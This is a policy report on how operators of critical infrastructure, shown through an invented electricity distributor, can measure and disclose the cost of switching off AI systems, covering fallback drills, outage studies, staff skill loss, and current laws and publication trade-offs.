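American grid operators already drill for the loss of a control center. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, required a yearly test in an older rule, *Standard EOP-008-1*. Operators had to measure the time from the simulated loss until the backup was fully working, then run the backup for at least two continuous hours. The later version, *EOP-008-2*, allows at most two hours for the transition. A similar test would show whether the distributor can start switching by hand, but a two-hour run is too short to reveal tired crews or a bad handover between shifts.

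CISA's CI Fortify initiative aims for operators to sustain essential services in isolation for longer, for weeks or even months, SecurityWeek reports. CISA recommends that operators practice the move to manual operation in drills as well as write plans for it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Isolation includes disconnecting from third-party networks, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). That would also cut an operator off from any AI system in the cloud, so an operator that rehearses isolation is also rehearsing a switch-off of those systems, even if it doesn't intend to.

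The distributor first has to decide which systems to stop in the drill. If it turns off only the automatic switching, controllers will still see the AI system's load forecast, and crews will still get directions from dispatch software in the same cloud. A real stop could remove both, so the drill should too. To limit the risk, the distributor can confine the drill to one district of 100,000 customers and run it for 24 hours, which includes a night and a shift change. A district that size has a real fault only every two or three days, so an instructor also reports staged faults. Crews drive to each location and practise the switching on equipment that supplies no customers.

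The drill should take place only when the forecast is calm and no lines are out for maintenance. The distributor should deliver batteries beforehand to people in the district who use medical equipment at home. It should also keep the AI system running, with its output hidden and its ability to act disabled. Controllers can then hand control back within minutes, and the system's log will show what it would have done at each real fault. The distributor can replay the staged faults through the system afterwards.

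Crews and controllers should know the month of the drill but not the day, because the drill also tests the call-out. The duty manager, the safety officer, the regulator and the local hospital need the exact date. Once staff arrive, someone should tell them it is a drill, since nobody should handle high-voltage equipment while unsure whether the emergency is real.

The distributor writes down its predictions beforehand, because otherwise almost any result can pass for success. It then measures:

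- the time to revert, with staff travel and technical setup logged separately
- errors, including wrong steps that a second person caught
- the backlog, as the number of faults waiting every half hour
- the service lost, in customer-hours, compared with what the AI system would have achieved

The conditions for aborting a drill also need to be in writing, and one named person should be able to abort it without asking anyone. Reasons might include a switching error on live equipment, a real fault that leaves a patient at home without power for an hour, or a worsening wind forecast. An aborted drill still produces a result. If the safety officer stops it after five hours because faults have piled up, the distributor has learned how long its fallback lasts at that workload.

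The distributor's last drill staged six faults, too few to tell whether the average time to reconnect customers is above 75 minutes, the level above which the distributor has promised an update in its disclosure. The average in the drill was 58 minutes. If individual times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 79 minutes. With 24 faults, the range would narrow to between 50 and 66 minutes.

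A yearly drill is also weak evidence that the fallback will start when needed. To be 95 percent confident that it fails to start less than one time in ten, the distributor would need 29 successful starts in a row. It could do this in under three years by calling out one crew each month and setting a few switches to manual, at a small fraction of the $200,000 cost of a full reversion.

### Correcting for a quiet day

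A drill in calm weather understates the cost of switching the system off, mainly because no queue of faults forms. Five crews can clear about 3.3 faults an hour, so they can handle six faults spread over an afternoon with little delay. The hypothetical storm causes ten faults an hour, so a backlog builds up.

Staging 60 faults would be impractical, but the distributor can put the crew time from its drill into the storm calculation. If *N* faults arrive steadily over *D* hours, and *c* crews each take *t* hours per fault, then as long as the crews can't keep up:

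average wait = ½ (*Nt*/*c* − *D*)

With 60 faults over six hours, five crews and 1.5 hours per repair, the average wait is six hours, as in the original estimate. Suppose old repair records show that jobs take a third longer in storms because of darkness and blocked roads. At two hours per repair, the average wait becomes nine hours. The storm would then cost $18 million instead of $12 million, and the 30-day average would rise from $6.5 million to $8.3 million, even though the drill went as predicted.

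Crews may also slow down once a queue forms. The distributor can test this by staging ten faults an hour for two hours and measuring whether five crews still clear 3.3 an hour when a dozen are waiting. It should choose the crews at random from the roster, because managers tend to send their best people to drills.

Drills also produce flattering results when every other service is working. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) describes how Microsoft email, American air travel and JPMorgan Chase's banking services all failed within days of each other in November 2026. Companies and officials blamed many of the failures on misconfigurations and faulty updates. An operator that calls in its staff by email could have been unable to reach them that week, so at least one drill should remove an ordinary service as well as the AI.

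### Outages and bans as natural experiments

Unplanned outages let researchers study people who suddenly lose an AI tool, without the self-selection that complicates studies of who adopts one. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on the tool. Eight outages occurred during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading volume fell by about 10 percent of its average level. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage and was sharper for companies that released news that day.

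The 10 percent figure is of little use for infrastructure, because an investor can postpone a trade more easily than a utility can postpone its response to a fault. The timing is more useful, because it shows that a 20-minute drill could have missed the effect entirely. The larger fall for companies with news also fits the pattern seen in the distributor's storm, that losing the tool does the most harm when there is the most to process.

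Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, examined building software separately from running it. The study matched a registry of 5,868 outages at AI and related technology providers with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of its usual level. It was 66 percent two days later and 123 percent three days later, although the rebound could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15 percent below their usual level. Arbitrage trades by programs already in use continued at 99 percent of their normal rate.

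Those programs have to act in milliseconds, so they could never have waited for a reply from a cloud model. An AI system that operates switches is different because it does the live work itself. But the result carries over well to operators that use AI to write and maintain their control software. During an outage, their systems would keep running, but fixes would have to wait. That delay may matter sooner than it used to. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Senator Mark Warner warned that AI now finds vulnerabilities so quickly that organizations are under enormous pressure to patch them immediately.

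Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 lasted about four weeks and is the closest public case to an ordered stop. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before and after the ban began. Experienced developers' overall output hardly changed, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to record any output in the first two business days of the ban, possibly because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

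Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different result for the same ban. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it, and found that losing ChatGPT cut output by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Novices had gained the most output from having the tool. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had reported a 50 percent drop in the likelihood of a software release over the first two business days, followed by a quick recovery.

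Estimates of the ban's effect therefore include a halving, no overall effect and a modest loss, depending on what the researchers counted and for how long. An operator could similarly pick whichever measure of its own drill gave the result it wanted, which is another reason to choose the measures beforehand. The ban was also a mild test, because developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was far less capable than current models. For a utility whose planners use a chatbot, 6.4 percent is a reasonable first guess at the loss in the early days of adoption, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of losing a system that runs equipment.

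Investors expected a larger loss. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during the ban on ChatGPT, the share prices of Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI fell by about 9 percent relative to those of firms with less. That figure doesn't measure the cost of four weeks without ChatGPT, because share prices reflect years of future profits and nobody knew when the ban would end.

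Outages also test whether a second model is a sound fallback. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of September 3, 2026, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the outages overlapped and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, but that nobody had confirmed a common cause. The coding tool Cursor can use models from several providers, but it also had problems, which it blamed on the failures at Grok and Claude, according to the International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

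An operator can roughly estimate this risk from Wu's registry. Over 22 months, it lists 887 hours of disruption for developers using OpenAI's services and 838 for those using Anthropic's, or a little over 5 percent of the time each. If the disruptions were independent, both companies would have trouble at once for about 25 hours a year. That figure may be too high, because many disruptions affect only some models, or too low if some disruptions have shared causes. Providers' status reports seldom help show which, because 95 percent of them give no root cause. Among those that do, the most common cause is a failure at a cloud provider the company depends on.

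### Skill loss and the rising cost curve

The distributor's estimate treats crew time as fixed, but crews who never switch by hand may get slower. The best-known evidence that AI use erodes skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 they performed without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

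The study was observational, so a change in patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have growths, the detection rate among the remaining patients would be lower even if the doctors had lost no skill. However, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that detection fell despite patient and procedural factors that would normally raise it.

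*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, some before AI was introduced, some with it and some after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure. A moderate loss is still possible, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a 24 percent fall in their odds of finding a polyp.

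Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. For an operator, that would mean staff perform worst on the first night of a long stop, while the operator is also trying to get its fallback running, and recover as the stop continues.

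People may even learn from using AI. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. A tool that advises control-room staff could have this effect, but staff would learn little from a system that operates switches by itself. The distributor's crews could also lose their skills faster than the doctors in both colonoscopy studies, because the doctors kept performing the procedure while the crews would stop switching altogether.

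Nobody has measured that rate for switching crews. Suppose each year without practice adds 10 percent to the time a crew spends on a fault, and everything else stays the same. The cost of a 30-day stop would be:

| Years since deployment | Minutes per fault | No storm | One storm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | $2.9 million | $14.9 million | $6.5 million |
| 1 | 99 | $3.0 million | $16.8 million | $7.1 million |
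| 3 | 120 | $3.1 million | $21.1 million | $8.5 million |
| 5 | 145 | $3.3 million | $26.3 million | $10.2 million |

After five years, the cost has risen by 13 percent without a storm and by 76 percent with one. When crews work more slowly, each customer waits through all the delays ahead of them in the queue, so the problem would hardly show in a calm month. The table leaves out the seven crew members who will reach retirement age by 2029.

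The same figures can be used to set a budget for practice. If there is a 5 percent chance of a 30-day stop in year five, keeping crews at 90 minutes per fault would be worth about $180,000 that year. The distributor could spend it by having crews switch some ordinary faults by hand, though the customers affected would wait longer.

### Published losses and closure costs

An operator can also compare its estimate with published losses from past failures, provided it checks what those losses include. On July 19, 2024, a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers running Microsoft's software around the world. Five days later, Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, published *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), and most news reports repeated its figure. That total covers the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

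Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted one in four of the companies, at an average cost of $43.6 million each. Dividing the estimated $5.4 billion total by that average gives about 124 companies. Losses ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. Health care lost $1.94 billion and banking $1.15 billion, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Outage Losses Estimated at a Staggering $5.4B*. A utility that used the $43.6 million average in its own disclosure would be relying on a figure that mostly reflects losses in health care, banking and airlines.

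Other published figures are much smaller because they count only what insurers would pay. Parametrix estimated that insurers would cover only $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and have low policy limits. Neither this estimate nor the $5.4 billion includes losses to small firms, public bodies or the public. The Bangkok Post's *Hospitals around the world hobbled by massive tech outage* describes a patient in Maryland who lost her slot for surgery she needed to continue dialysis, and emergency operators in New Hampshire who could see calls but not answer them. A hospital's lost revenue is a poor measure of either harm. To compare its own total with the $5.4 billion, an operator should therefore exclude its customers' losses and report them separately.

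The CrowdStrike outage is also an imperfect model for the loss of an AI system. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* warned insurers not to rely on that outage alone when modeling cloud failures, and found that industries with many physical computers took longer to recover. An outage of a cloud AI system would leave no crashed machines to repair, so service could return faster, though it might never return if the system was ordered to stop.

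Nuclear decommissioning suggests that closure costs estimated years in advance can be too low. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2024 that the expected cost of cleaning up Sellafield had reached £136 billion, nearly a fifth more than in 2019. Most of the work remains, so the final error is unknown. Sellafield is an extreme case, with old waste and a timetable of about a century, so the size of its increase is no guide to software projects. But the people who estimate the cost of a distant closure rarely have to pay it, and the same is true of a manager who signs an AI contract and leaves before it ends. The Pentagon's forecast for removing Claude, which covered work that began immediately, was much closer, at most 39 days over its 180-day limit. A disclosure should show its old estimates beside the new ones so that readers can see whether they always rise.

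### When to revise a disclosure

The update events in the disclosure catch changes that someone records, such as a new model version. Gradual changes need a calendar. Grid operators already work to one: FERC's *Approvals of Reliability Standards*, from the US federal energy regulator, describes a rule requiring them to review and approve their backup plan every year as well as test it. For the distributor, a workable schedule would be:

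| When | What to do | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Call out one crew without notice | Time to revert |
| Every three months | Count staff who have recently switched by hand | Trained staff and number of crews |
| Within two weeks of a real outage | Compare the losses with the prediction | Any figure that fell outside its stated range |
| Every year, before the storm season | Run a 24-hour drill with a two-hour overload | Switch-off cost, with and without a storm |
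| Every year | Get a new quote and run last year's faults through the replacement | Switchover time and cost |
| A year before the contract ends | Recalculate everything, including a stop that also affects the neighbors | The whole disclosure |

The contract review comes a year early because an unprepared distributor needs 12 months to move.

Between these dates, a reader can look for signs that an estimate is out of date. The last drill may predate the current model version, or the people it timed may have left. The AI system may now handle more faults in a day than crews have ever handled by hand. A reader also has reason to question a switch-off cost that never changes, or one that falls every year without a drill to support it. On the figures above, if a distributor still reported $6.5 million after three years without practice, its estimate would be $2 million too low.

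## What present law requires, and who sees the information

The invented distributor would probably have broken no law if it had never written its disclosure. The EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore and China have rules on parts of the subject, such as registering an AI system, testing a fallback or telling a regulator about a new supplier. None of the main ones requires an operator to publish the cost of switching off an AI system before deploying it, or to file that cost in confidence.

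Authorities receive some of the other facts in a disclosure. How much they learn depends on the sector, and the information often comes from the supplier, who knows little about the operator's fallback.

### The EU AI Act and its national registers

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the EU's AI Act requires a supplier to register a high-risk AI system in a mostly public EU database before placing it on the market or putting it into service. High-risk critical infrastructure systems instead "shall be registered at national level" under the European Commission's *Article 49*, the current text of the registration rule.

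That sentence doesn't specify who must register the system, when, with what information, or whether the public may read the entry. For AI used in policing and border control, the same article, Article 49, lists the fields, creates a secure section of the EU database and limits access to the Commission and certain national authorities. Member states will presumably decide for themselves whether to open the infrastructure registers to the public, and security gives them an obvious reason not to.

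Operators have even less to report than suppliers. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems, but not infrastructure systems, and private operators have no duty to register. Unless national law adds a duty for operators, a register might list Supplier A's product without showing that the distributor uses it.

The starting date for registration is also unclear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk infrastructure systems to December 2, 2027, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter. Article 49, on registration, is in Section 5, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, so in practice suppliers will probably have nothing to register until December 2027.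 The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives no separate date for registration.

Many existing systems may never appear in a register. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before December 2, 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but a private distributor could run the same AI system outside the Act for a decade. All 26 of the distributor's trained switching staff might retire in that time, and this wouldn't count as a change in the system's design.

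### Which infrastructure systems count

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would narrow the group further. To count as high-risk infrastructure AI, a system must be a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A member state must also have designated the operator as critical under a separate EU directive. Hospitals and payment networks aren't on this list, although other parts of the Act cover some of the AI they use.

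Under the draft, a safety component is one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting dangerous behavior or triggering a safe stop. Systems that only improve efficiency or cut costs don't qualify. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution and stability as high-risk, but not forecasting demand to optimize the grid if other systems handle safety.

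Going by those examples, the distributor's fault isolation would probably count, but its load forecasting wouldn't. The register would then omit load forecasting, even though controllers rely on the forecast to approve hand switching, which is the fallback.

The Commission would exclude a traffic-flow tool because traffic systems can function without it and it doesn't directly protect anyone's safety, even though it may affect the availability of services. This is a reasonable test of whether a product is dangerous, but it will miss many of the systems that a dependence disclosure is meant to find, because the cost of switching a system off is largely lost availability.

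The July regulation could bring some of them back. Its definition of a safety component covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety, whatever the supplier intended them for. A lawyer could argue that losing fault isolation during a storm endangers a patient on a home breathing machine. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) date from May, before the regulation was final, and state that they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

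The draft does take fallbacks into account, but in a way that could leave an authority with less information. Under the draft, anyone deciding whether a system is a safety component should consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. A supplier could therefore conclude that an AI system with a good backup isn't high-risk and needn't be in the register. That may be correct at the time, but the passage doesn't require anyone to reassess the decision if the operator later removes the backup.

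Suppliers may not know whether the rules apply to them, because an operator doesn't have to reveal that its government has designated it as critical. The European Commission suggests that suppliers could meet the high-risk requirements regardless of who buys the product, or that operators could write those requirements into their contracts without explaining why.

Member states set the penalties. National authorities supervise infrastructure systems, even when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, a combination the Commission's AI Office normally supervises. If a model used across Europe had to be switched off, someone would need to combine up to 27 national registers to find the affected systems, then ask the suppliers who their customers were.

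### What EU financial firms tell their supervisors

The EU bank register comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must report new technology contracts to their supervisor at least once a year and provide the full register on request. Member states set the penalties for failing to do so.

DORA also requires a firm to inform its supervisor in good time about any planned contract for a technology service that supports a critical or important function, and to do the same when a function becomes critical or important. The first duty lets the supervisor ask about the fallback while the firm can still negotiate. The second could alert the supervisor to a bank that adopted an AI system as a convenience and slowly came to rely on it, but only if the bank notices the change.

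Neither notice has to include a switch-off cost. Firms must also have exit plans for these services and test them.

National supervisors pass the registers to three EU financial authorities, which use them to identify suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025 the authorities published their first list of critical suppliers. The 19 companies on it included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main product is an AI model. A bank that uses a model through a cloud provider may record only the cloud provider at rank 1, so heavy reliance on one model could be hard to see in the data.

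The authorities have said they do not plan to create a public database of the registers. The public can therefore see which suppliers the authorities consider critical, but not which banks use them or for what.

### Montana's shutdown rule and what replaced it

In early 2025 Montana came close to requiring much of what a disclosure would record. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covered critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. It would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The operator would also have had to adopt a plan for continuing without the AI system, including a fallback, and review and test it every year. Before a full shutdown, the operator would have had to consider the disruption that might follow.

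Legislators removed all of this before passing the bill. The law now in force, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), requires the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". In the policy, the operator must consider a recognized framework, such as NIST's. (The law also cites an international standard as ISO/IEC 4200, presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001.) A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

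A conscientious operator could still produce a decent plan, because NIST's framework covers ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system. But the law only requires the operator to consider the framework. It also sets no deadline, so the operator could wait until it was too late to measure the original fallback.

The final text also covers fewer systems. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Montana Legislature did not define. In Colorado's 2024 AI law, the phrase meant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, a system that opens and closes switches on a power line might not qualify. The law also excludes chatbots with an acceptable use policy that bans unlawful content, so it probably would not cover a public chatbot that planners use to turn fault reports into switching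 instructions.

The act does not require the operator to file or publish the policy, so an authority would have to ask to learn that a plant had none. The act also sets no penalty for failing to write one.

Another change may matter more in the long run. The act mainly limits government restrictions on the use of computing to those that are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The examples of a compelling interest in the original bill included ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure could be shut down and returned to human control. The enacted version replaced this with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The examples aren't exhaustive, and a later statute could override the act. But a state agency or city that required a dependence disclosure before deployment might have to defend that requirement in court without the example that would have best supported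 it.

Lawmakers in Ohio and New Hampshire have also proposed right-to-compute measures. Drafters of further measures can use either of two Montana texts as a model, but only the one that failed deals with the fallback directly.

### The US bill on stopping AI systems

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the federal government the power to order AI systems stopped. It was introduced in the House as H.R. 9917 on July 23. It is still only a bill, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

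The July 13 print of Representative Ted Lieu's bill would place the duties on large AI developers, defined as companies that make a costly AI system available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The developer would have to be able to stop the system and cut off users, and would have to report serious incidents to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. A power company that only uses the system would not have to report anything.

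The Secretary would act through the director of CISA and, when writing the rules for developers, would have to consider two matters closely related to disclosure: the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require a way to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. An earlier version would help if the fault came with a newer one, but not if the supplier's cloud had failed.

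These considerations apply to the rules, while a separate clause governs emergency orders. An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. In terms of the stopping rule *p* > *C/H*, the clause covers the danger, *p* and *H*, but doesn't mention *C*, the cost of stopping. A careful Secretary would weigh the disruption anyway, and a court might decide that proportionality requires it, but the Secretary would have no filings from which to estimate the cost. In the invented example, stopping one model for 30 days cost three neighboring distributors $28.5 million on average, and none of them would have had to report its share.

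After an order, the developer would have to notify operators and users where practicable and tell them how much the order might affect them. The developer is poorly placed to judge this. Supplier A can see how often the distributor's system calls its model, but not that only five crews can switch by hand at once, or that the neighbors would need the same help. The bill sets no notice period before the system stops, so the distributor might receive the warning after its AI system had gone down, and would then need up to three hours to bring in its crews.

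CISA might be able to get the facts by subpoena instead. The bill would let it subpoena testimony and documents, and this power isn't expressly limited to developers, so CISA could probably demand a utility's fallback plan. But a subpoena can't produce a plan that was never written, and CISA might not learn that a utility has none until an emergency.

Information that developers submit would be exempt from federal, state, local and tribal disclosure laws if it wasn't already public. The exemption doesn't mention operators, so a utility that voluntarily reported the cost of switching off its AI systems would have to rely on other laws to keep that information confidential. This gives its lawyers a reason to advise against reporting it.

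Developers would face fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, with the reasons for it and the actions ordered. The report wouldn't have to include what the stop cost, so nobody could use the reports to check earlier estimates.

### Britain, Singapore and China

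British financial rules require banks and insurers to identify their important services and set something close to a maximum tolerable outage for each. This "impact tolerance" is the most disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. They keep a written self-assessment, which regulators see on request, and must notify regulators of material outsourcing. These rules apply whether or not the service uses AI.

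The main reporting duty for British energy and water companies begins after something has gone wrong. Under rules from 2018, they must tell their regulator within 72 hours about any incident that significantly affects an essential service, and the maximum fine is £17 million. An operator whose staff could no longer work without its AI system would have nothing to report until the system failed.

Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions are specific to AI but less binding. When they take effect in October 2027, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will be able to examine an institution's AI inventory and risk assessments as part of its supervision. Breaching a MAS guideline isn't an offense in itself, but it can affect how MAS judges the institution. The guidelines don't create a public register or apply to power and water companies.

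Under China's *Cybersecurity Review Measures*, in force in their current form since 2022, an operator of critical information infrastructure must assess, before buying a network product or service, whether it could affect national security. If it could, the operator must apply for a government review. One factor in the review is how much a supply interruption would harm the operator's continuity. An operator that uses a product without a required review can be fined one to ten times the purchase price.

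This has the right timing for a dependence disclosure and covers one of the right questions. But its purpose is national security, and the operator is the first to judge whether a purchase is relevant. A reliable domestic AI system might raise no concern even if the operator planned to dismiss everyone who could do the work by hand.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who reports | What they report | When | Who sees it | Penalty |
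|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure systems | Probably the supplier | That a high-risk system exists; Article 49 sets no fields | Probably from December 2027 | Each member state decides | Each member state decides |
| DORA | Financial firms | Technology contracts, with rough ratings of how replaceable some suppliers are | Yearly, plus notice of planned contracts for critical functions | Supervisors | Each member state decides |
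| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Nobody | Nothing; the operator writes a policy for itself | After deployment, with no deadline | The operator | None in the act |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Large AI developers | Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million over an emergency order |
| British financial rules | Banks and insurers | Material outsourcing; a self-assessment of resilience | When outsourcing; on request | Regulators | Fines that regulators set case by case |
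| Singapore's AI guidelines | Financial institutions | AI inventory and risk assessments, which they keep themselves | From October 2027, when MAS asks | MAS | None directly |
| China's review measures | Infrastructure operators | The national security risk of a purchase | Before use, if the purchase may affect national security | Government reviewers | One to ten times the purchase price |

A legislature could assemble most of a disclosure rule from these texts. DORA requires advance notice and a further report when a function becomes critical. Montana's abandoned draft included an annual test of the fallback, and Britain's financial rules set a limit against which to judge the result. The legislature would still have to write a requirement to disclose the cost of switching an AI system off, and extend the whole rule to the power and water companies that most of these texts leave out.

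## How much can be published without exposing weaknesses or trade secrets

Most laws that require operators to report leave the reports with regulators, so few customers could read them. If the invented distributor published its whole disclosure, a patient with a home breathing machine could learn that a severe storm might leave them without power for 12 hours, but an attacker could learn from the same entry that only five crews can operate switches by hand at once.

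### The case for publication

Customers would bear $4.2 million of the $6.5 million average cost of a 30-day stop. If the distributor files its disclosure in confidence, customers can't object to a weak fallback or prepare for it. Industry often accepts that people who bear a risk should be told about it, at least if they live nearby. Beierle (2003), in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure*, found that companies championed local communities' right to know about risks even while fighting over what to put online.

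Outsiders can also catch errors. A retired controller might notice that the 20 people who would switch by hand are the same people who repair lines in a storm, which an official with 60 disclosures to read could easily miss. The two neighboring distributors would see that all three companies rely on Supplier A and so can't count on borrowing each other's crews.

A confidential disclosure is easy to ignore. The distributor left its switchover price blank, and an authority could keep that disclosure on file for years without asking why. If the blank were public, a journalist could ask both the distributor and the authority to explain it.

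Publication seems to have changed companies' behavior. Since the late 1980s, American factories have reported their chemical releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Beierle reports that releases fell by 46 percent in the register's first 11 years, although other forces contributed.

### The case for secrecy

A single disclosure is of limited use to an attacker, who could find some of the same information elsewhere, as when Amazon and Duke Energy publicized their work together. A national collection of disclosures would be far more dangerous. An attacker could search it for a region where three distributors rely on the same model and none has rehearsed working without it at night, and then time an attack to coincide with a storm.

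Contract prices and notice periods are often confidential, and suppliers may refuse to sell to an operator that has to publish them. According to Beierle, chemical companies also worried that competitors could piece together scattered data into a "mosaic" of how a factory works. The distributor would also want to keep some figures from its own supplier. If Supplier A knew that a planned move would cost $2.0 million, it would know roughly how much more it could charge.

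Operators would also write less candidly if their disclosures were published. In its disclosure, the distributor admits that it has held no drill at night or in a storm. If its lawyers expected that admission to be quoted in court, they might replace it with "we hold regular drills", which is true but omits the gap. The authority would then know less than if the distributor had filed in confidence.

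### Worst-case accident plans at chemical plants

People have argued for more than 25 years about how much American chemical plants should disclose. In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress required plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to write risk management plans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) traces the requirement to the Bhopal disaster in India and a series of American accidents. Each plan had to estimate how a worst-case release would affect people nearby, and Congress wanted the plans to be public.

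EPA designed an electronic form so it could post the risk management plans online. EPA and the Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) reports that the FBI objected because anyone in the world could anonymously search the plans for a plant to attack. EPA left the worst-case sections off its website, but people could still have requested them electronically under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them elsewhere. Congress blocked such requests for at least a year with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act (1999). The act also called for assessments of the security risk and safety benefit of disclosure, followed by a rule based on both.

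The security assessment found that the most useful details for an attacker were how far a chemical could travel, how many people lived within that distance, and what buildings were there. The benefits assessment found that publication would probably lead to fewer and less severe accidents. It relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, where factories that the press had labeled the worst polluters later cut their releases much more than others did. Factories with fairly low releases also made larger cuts if they had received bad press, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the worst polluters having had the most to cut.

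Neither assessment quantified its conclusion. The agencies decided against full publication partly because attackers could use the information at once, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer.

Their compromise is still in force. *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides for at least 50 reading rooms. A visitor who shows photo identification may read the worst-case sections for up to ten plants a month, plus those for plants that could affect their own area. Visitors can't remove or photocopy anything. An online tool shows whether an address might be within reach of a release. Local officials may also pass on the facts, even in writing, as long as they don't use the plan's format.

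The rule allows some of the worst-case data to be posted online, including the assumed wind speed, the local topography and the plant's safety systems, but not how far the gas would travel.

Hardly anyone uses the reading rooms. EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* reports 227 visits in one three-year period, 76 in the next and about 30 in the third. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, and says that none of the state and local agencies EPA contacted for its previous review had recorded any. The address tool, which people can use from home, received only 349 inquiries in 2019, although the country has more than 11,000 of these plants.

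Low use doesn't prove that people aren't interested in the information. Beierle points out that residents may never learn about local risks unless journalists or advocacy groups tell them, and that the reading rooms largely exclude those groups.

### Effects on safety and security

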